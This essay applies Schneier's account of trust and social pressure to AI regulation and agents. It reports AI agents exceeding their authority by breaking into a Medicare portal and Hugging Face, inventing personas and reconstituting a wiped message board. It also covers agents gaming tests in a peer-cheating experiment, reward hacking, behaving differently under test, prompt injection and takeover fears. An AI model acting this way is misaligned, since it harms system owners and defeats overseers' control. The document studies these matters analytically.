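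According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A customer whose assistant steers her to an overpriced hotel would therefore get no compensation, even though this is the kind of betrayal that worries Schneier most.

The Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament demanded its return. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough.

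The United States relies more on promises. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check. The companies also hire their own auditors, much as banks before 2008 paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds.

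Schneier classes audits as security systems, and a company that breaks a public promise may lose some reputation. But the commitments are voluntary, so they add little institutional pressure. Some states have gone further. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company expects to be caught one time in ten, a $1 million fine cancels a gain of $100,000 per violation.

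### A duty of loyalty

Doctors, lawyers and accountants need their clients' secrets to do their work, and in return the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' interests. Schneier wanted the same for AI assistants. In an April 2024 version of the essay on Schneier on Security, he placed this duty on the company that controls the assistant. The legal scholar Jack Balkin had developed the idea for online companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016).

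Courts already enforce such a duty in ordinary commerce. An agent advised the buyers of a Monte Carlo hotel while taking an undisclosed €10 million from the seller, and in 2014 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the money belonged to the buyers. An AI company with a similar duty would have to hand over its secret commissions. That would be simpler than proving how much worse each customer's room was, but it wouldn't deter much by itself, because a company that had to give back its gains one time in ten would still profit.

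Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and that a business that depends on targeted advertising can't be loyal to its users without giving up much of its income. They also feared that the proposal would distract from breaking up dominant companies. Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors must pursue profit within the law, and that a duty to users would be part of the law.

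Balkin has the stronger legal argument, particularly since boards have more latitude than Schneier's book acknowledged, but Khan and Pozen are more convincing on incentives. A company will lobby hard against a duty that forbids most of what it earns money from, and will interpret the duty narrowly if it becomes law. The conflict is milder for an assistant funded by subscriptions, which is one reason it matters whether chatbots carry advertising. Schneier may have dropped the proposal because his data wallet does part of the same job through engineering, but this is a guess.

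### Security and integrity

The 2025 additions concern a different culprit, the attacker who undermines a system's integrity. In security, integrity is the assurance that data and computation are correct and that nobody has tampered with them. Schneier's everyday examples include the undo button and the checksum, a number used to detect whether a file has changed. Stickers that make a self-driving car misread a road sign are an attack on integrity. So is prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in text that an AI will read, and the AI treats it as a legitimate instruction.

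A hotel owner could use prompt injection to make visiting AI agents book his hotel. The customer would get the same bad room as if the hotel had paid the AI company, although the company had only left a security flaw unfixed. Rules against kickbacks alone would therefore not make the assistant trustworthy.

The law already sets some security requirements. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). Integrity is harder to legislate than security. Schneier asks whether engineers can build a system with integrity out of parts that lack it, says only that the answer "isn't obviously yes", and thinks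 the problem still needs fundamental research. Until that research is done, legislators can demand tests, records and quick repairs, but they can't usefully demand a guarantee of integrity.

### Public models

Schneier uses "public model" to mean a politically accountable model that universities, non-profit groups or governments build, and that anyone can run and build on. A corporate chatbot doesn't qualify, even if it is free to use or a government has licensed it. He wants public models to counterbalance corporate AI, not replace it.

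Switzerland's Apertus comes close. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published the model, the code and the sources of the training data, and they respected websites' requests to stay out of that data. Few companies are as open. The model covers more than a thousand languages, including Romansh. But Apertus was only about as capable as Meta's Llama 3 models from 2024, so it was about a year behind when it was released, and commercial models have improved greatly since. BLOOM, which about a thousand researchers built in 2022 using a French public supercomputer, also lagged behind commercial models.

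Most people will choose the assistant that works best, so a weaker model won't put pressure on commercial companies by taking their customers. It could still be useful for comparison. A regulator could give Apertus and a commercial assistant the same thousand hotel listings and check whether the commercial one favours hotels that pay. That would raise the chance of detection, without which the fines are a weak deterrent.

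A government might also shape a public model to serve its own purposes. Schneier's safeguard is political accountability, which works only as well as the country's politics. The Swiss developers of Apertus offer a stronger one, since outsiders can examine how the model was trained and run it on their own machines. The 2025 version of Schneier's proposal weakens this outside scrutiny by allowing public models to train on secret data, such as medical records. Protecting patients' privacy is a good reason for the secrecy, but outsiders then have to take more on trust.

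### Driverless cars

All of this assumes that governments are able and willing to regulate. Schneier admits that they have a lot of trouble regulating ordinary corporations, asks why anyone should expect them to manage AI, and answers only that they have to. In November 2026 he was gloomier, writing that very little will get done "as long as money controls politics". A reader replied by asking who watches the watchers. Regulation has sometimes failed even in aviation, one of his favourite examples. Its rules have made flying very safe, but the American regulator left much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

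Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless-car safety, found the same weakness in his field. In *Social vs. Interpersonal Trust and AV Safety* (2023), he accused car companies of asking the public to trust their software as if it were a superhuman driver. Software isn't restrained, as human drivers are, by conscience or the fear of jail or points on a licence, so the public needs rules that put pressure on the company. Koopman thought those rules were so weak that they barely existed, and he blamed the companies' lobbying and their capture of regulators.

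Schneier was writing after an accident in San Francisco in October 2023, when a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. Cruise later paid about $2 million in federal penalties for incomplete and false reports. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the penalties can hardly have mattered. California had a much greater effect on the company when it suspended Cruise's permits, which took its driverless cars off the state's roads.

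Koopman also thought that the software had a long way to go before it drove better than people. Waymo, Google's sister company, has since produced strong evidence that its software drives better than people do. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but companies have to report such crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check much of it. This is the right sort of reason for social trust, but we can learn little from an average about how the cars handle rare situations.

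On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

California did roughly what Schneier recommends here. It restricted the company without waiting for a casualty, and left alone the city service, which has a good safety record. It could do this because Waymo needs the state's permission to operate, and because police can see when a car tries to drive around them. AI companies mostly don't need permission to offer a chatbot, and no official is watching when it recommends the wrong hotel.

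## Whether the four pressures can work on AI systems themselves

Schneier's case for regulating companies assumes that a human is always responsible for what an AI does. In the 2023 talk posted on Schneier on Security, he expected this to hold in the near future but added, "Maybe that won't be true forever". Three years later he wrote about AIs that hack systems "on their own, not even maliciously".

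*AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026) defines a hack as something that a system permits but that its designers neither expected nor wanted. Tax loopholes and gerrymandering are both hacks by this definition. Schneier expects AI systems to find hacks in tax codes and financial regulations as well as in software. Sometimes a person will ask for them, but he thinks it is worse when nobody asks, because then nobody may ever find out.

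### Coffee and emissions tests

If Schneier asked someone to get him a coffee, they would pour a cup from the nearest pot or walk to the corner shop. They wouldn't hand him a bag of raw beans, take a stranger's cup or buy a plantation. He wouldn't need to rule these out, because people understand the context. An AI may not understand it, so it can complete the task in a way its user didn't intend. Schneier calls this genie behaviour, after the genies who grant a wish exactly as worded and make the wisher regret it.

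Schneier uses the established term reward hacking for much the same thing, an AI reaching its goal in a way its designers didn't intend. One researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, but it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back to detect collisions.

Schneier uses the Volkswagen scandal of 2015 to show how serious this could get. The company's engineers had programmed its cars to detect an emissions test and behave differently during it, and they got away with it for years. Schneier thinks an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might come up with the same trick without any concept of cheating. Conscience or the fear of disgrace or prison could have stopped a Volkswagen engineer, but if an AI invents the trick, the engineers may not know about it and so have no reason to feel guilty.

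*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that year's AI incidents, distinguishes kinds of failure that Schneier groups together. An agent that brings raw beans follows the letter of the request but misses its point. The vacuum cleaner exploited the signal its trainer used to judge it. An agent that takes a stranger's cup exceeds its authority. A better-worded request would prevent the mistake with the beans, and a rear sensor would fix the problem with the vacuum cleaner, but the stranger needs protection however badly the user worded the request.

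### An agent in the Medicare portal

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in June 2026 when it tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

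It isn't obvious who defected here. Schneier's defectors break a norm and have a competing interest. The agent broke a norm, but it had only a task and no competing interest. OpenAI had one because it benefits from developing capable agents quickly, and it had run this agent with fewer safeguards than its customers get.

The next failure was purely human. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company didn't tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion. It emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later.

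Security failed on both sides, because OpenAI put too few limits on the agent and the portal let it in. Whatever substitute for a conscience the agent had gained from training didn't stop it either. Reputation and the law could pressure only OpenAI, and only after somebody outside the company knew what had happened.

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and had told OpenAI's chief executive so. In November his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could impose significant penalties, including on companies that don't report cyber incidents rapidly. A government review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Albanese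 did not answer directly when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law. OpenAI has therefore suffered some embarrassment, and the proposed penalties would apply to future cases.

Schneier (2026), in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, complains that the phrase "going rogue" deflects responsibility from the people who prompt an AI, who often work for the company that made it. The phrase doesn't seem to have had that effect in Australia, where the government pursued the companies even though the prime minister's media release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), referred to "a rogue AI agent".

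Schneier also thinks journalists exaggerate, and points out that the file the agents fetched in Australia was already public. But he seems to have confused two events. He was describing attempts on a different agency, while the headlines were about the Medicare portal, which did return non-public data.

Blaming the prompter works in this case because OpenAI both built the agent and set its task. When a customer sets the task, blaming the prompter would excuse the developer, whom Schneier wants to hold responsible. Lemieux and Abouzeid avoid this problem by separating blame from the duty to prevent the next incident. They divide that duty among developers, testing partners, operators and online platforms.

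### The pressures applied to an agent

Schneier devised his four pressures for people, and applying them to an AI agent is an extension of his model. The inequality used earlier for the stolen laptop shows how much changes. If an agent has no reputation to lose and no punishment to fear, it defects when

push to finish the task > trained reluctance + difficulty of beating security

Both terms on the right have to hold over a very large number of attempts. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by reviewing billions of test and training runs. If only one run in a million went wrong, a billion runs would still produce a thousand incidents.

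An agent's nearest equivalent to morals is the values its developer trained into it, which need to hold in situations the developer didn't foresee. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic has had mixed results. In four incidents during security exercises, its Claude models reached real computer systems although their instructions said they had no internet access. When Anthropic reran one scenario with added signs that the attack was unauthorised, the model attacked significantly less often. A different model had stopped on its own once it identified its target as a real company. So trained values can restrain an agent, but developers can't reliably check them beforehand. A model that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during the test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars met emissions limits only in the laboratory.

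For reputation to work, an agent needs a persistent identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes making agents "addressable", meaning that others can identify them, communicate with them and hold them to their obligations. An official register or a cryptographic address could provide this. The agent would also have to lose something when its reputation fell, but at present it can usually start again under another name. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to persuade a software maintainer to accept its code, and when someone challenged it, it considered adopting a new identity. It was like Schneier's stranger passing through town, except that it could change its identity at any time.

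Institutions would need some way to sanction the agent itself. Leibo and colleagues borrow one from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is out of reach. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, outlives its owner and then harms somebody. A court could seize the agent's money to compensate the victim, or halt its software to stop it. These sanctions would deter other agents only if their training made them give weight to such a loss.

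The ship is a poor model for the Medicare case because OpenAI was easy to find. Suing the agent would only have given the company a way to avoid responsibility. Developers can also penalise a model during training, which is perhaps the closest thing to punishing it, but this can backfire. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising a model's visible reasoning made that reasoning less useful for monitoring.

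Technical limits transfer to AI systems better than the other pressures do. A developer can cut an agent off from the internet, give it narrow permissions and have a separate system monitor it without knowing anything about its motives. But capable agents are good at finding holes in these limits, so the security gap now includes the time a company takes to close the holes its own agents find.

Companies also don't always use the limits they have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running. Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but didn't treat it as urgent.

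### Lessig's four forces

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had already asked how well an older, similar set of forces would restrain AI systems from telling falsehoods. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig proposed in 1998 that four forces regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market and "architecture", by which he meant the physical facts that make some actions impossible. His list resembles Schneier's, but it includes the market and does not list conscience separately.

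They expected legal and social sanctions to be weaker because these would fall on the people and organisations that deploy the systems. Laws against lying often require an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a machine, and a company can plausibly say that it never told its system to lie. An AI system needn't care about being shunned. The market restrains human liars because anyone who pays others to lie risks a whistleblower, but a company whose AI lies doesn't need human accomplices who might expose it.

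The Medicare case fits the prediction fairly well. People were angry at OpenAI, and it was unclear whether anyone had committed a crime. Evans and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem of intent by judging AI systems on what they say, asking only whether a system should have recognised a statement as probably false. Australia's "failure to prevent" offence would work similarly, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable steps, not on whether anyone wanted the harm.

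They were more hopeful about architecture, because a developer might one day build a system that is incapable of lying. They compare this to giving it moral qualms so strong that it would never consider a lie. Conscience and locks are harder to tell apart in an AI than in a person, because the developer supplies both. The distinction still matters. An agent with good values and the password to a bank account is only as safe as those values, but an agent without the password can't log in and empty the account, however badly its training went.

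### Do agents copy a colleague who cheats?

People are more likely to break a rule when they think everyone else is breaking it. This is hard to study because people choose their friends, so a thief whose friends steal may have been a thief before meeting them. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) avoided this problem in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* by assigning AI agents to colleagues at random.

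The researchers ran 420 teams of three agents in November 2026, using seven models, with each team using a single model. Each agent had to write a short program that would pass five automatic tests. Four tests matched the written specification and the fifth contradicted it, for instance by treating 1900 as a leap year. An agent could pass all five only by changing the tests or by writing the wrong answer into its program for that one case. The researchers counted either as cheating.

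A fourth team member, which the researchers scripted, then posted a message in the team's chat. In some teams it wrote that it had cheated and that everyone did. In others it wrote that it had left the test failing and explained why in its report. In the rest it stayed silent. The researchers also told half of the teams that a human auditor would read the chat. The percentages of agents that cheated were:

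| Model | Silent colleague | Honest colleague | Cheating colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3 | 45.0 | 98.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3 | 73.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
| **All** | **62.9** | **55.7** | **66.2** |

Both effects are statistically significant, but they depend heavily on one model. Among the 420 agents with an honest colleague, 30 fewer cheated than among the 420 with a silent one, and DeepSeek accounts for 20 of that difference. Of the agents that cheated, 13.7 percent excused it as normal practice when they had read, or could have read, a cheating colleague's message, compared with 3.4 percent when the colleague was silent. Several called it the team's norm, although the team had been working for only a few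 minutes.

GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the message. In 86 percent of its runs, it had written the wrong answer into its program before its colleague posted anything, so no example, good or bad, could have influenced what it wrote.

The researchers had forbidden the agents to discuss their tasks. Oddly, 6.3 percent of those who knew about the auditor did so anyway, compared with 3.2 percent of the others. Most of the posts by agents who knew about the auditor pointed out the faulty test, so they may have seen the auditor as someone to report problems to. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because the auditor was watching the chat and not the programs, and the agents had no reason to expect a penalty.

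The experiment used a single message and a fairly trivial rule, and newer versions of the models may behave differently. "Cheating" is also a harsh word for some of what happened. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. An agent that wrote in the wrong answer and openly said so still counted as a cheat, although that is closer to genie behaviour than to theft.

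Even so, the two Claude models faced the same contradictory instructions and never cheated. They also told the user about their colleague's cheating in about 90% of their reports, while no other model did so in more than 20%. Training evidently makes a large difference, at least to behaviour in this kind of task. The first author used Claude to help write the study's code and text, but software that anyone can inspect measured the cheating.

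### How far control could slip

In 2023 Schneier called the fear of an AI that pursues its goal at humanity's expense "weird". Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, said in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to keep it under control.

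Schneier and Christiano both worry about reward hacking. Christiano's concern is that training rewards models for high scores when it should reward them for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The two disagree about where this leads. Schneier expects AI systems to exploit a great many loopholes without understanding what they are breaking, while Christiano and Hinton fear systems that people can no longer correct or stop. In September 2026 Schneier wrote that human hackers equipped with AI worried him much more than AI acting autonomously, which is hard to reconcile with his view that unprompted hacking is the worse danger.

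The two views imply different tests. Schneier's view gains support whenever clearer instructions and tighter permissions stop the bad behaviour. It would be hard to defend if agents kept pursuing a goal after their controllers had corrected the instructions and tried to stop them. Christiano and Hinton's view would gain support if agents hid what they did or worked together against their overseers, or if models gamed their tests more as they improved. They would have reason to worry less if more capable models gamed their tests less and accepted correction even when they didn't know anyone was watching.

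Lemieux and Abouzeid's record of 2026 includes evidence for both. When Anthropic reran its incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for an older one. But the UK institute found that faulty instructions didn't fully explain its agents' misconduct, because some agents did the same things when their instructions were correct. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, coordinating through a message board they had improvised. OpenAI wiped the board while repairing an outage, and agents set it up again within days. This shows persistence but not quite resistance, because OpenAI wasn't trying to stop them at the time. Some agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical.

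Schneier could be right about responsibility even if Christiano and Hinton are right about control, because a company can be entirely to blame for an agent it cannot stop. But fines and lawsuits work mainly by making companies more careful after something has gone wrong, so they would do little to protect against a disaster no one could recover from. Permits and tests before release would help more, as long as the company can still switch its system off. For example, California could clear driverless cars from its freeways because Waymo was able to call them back.
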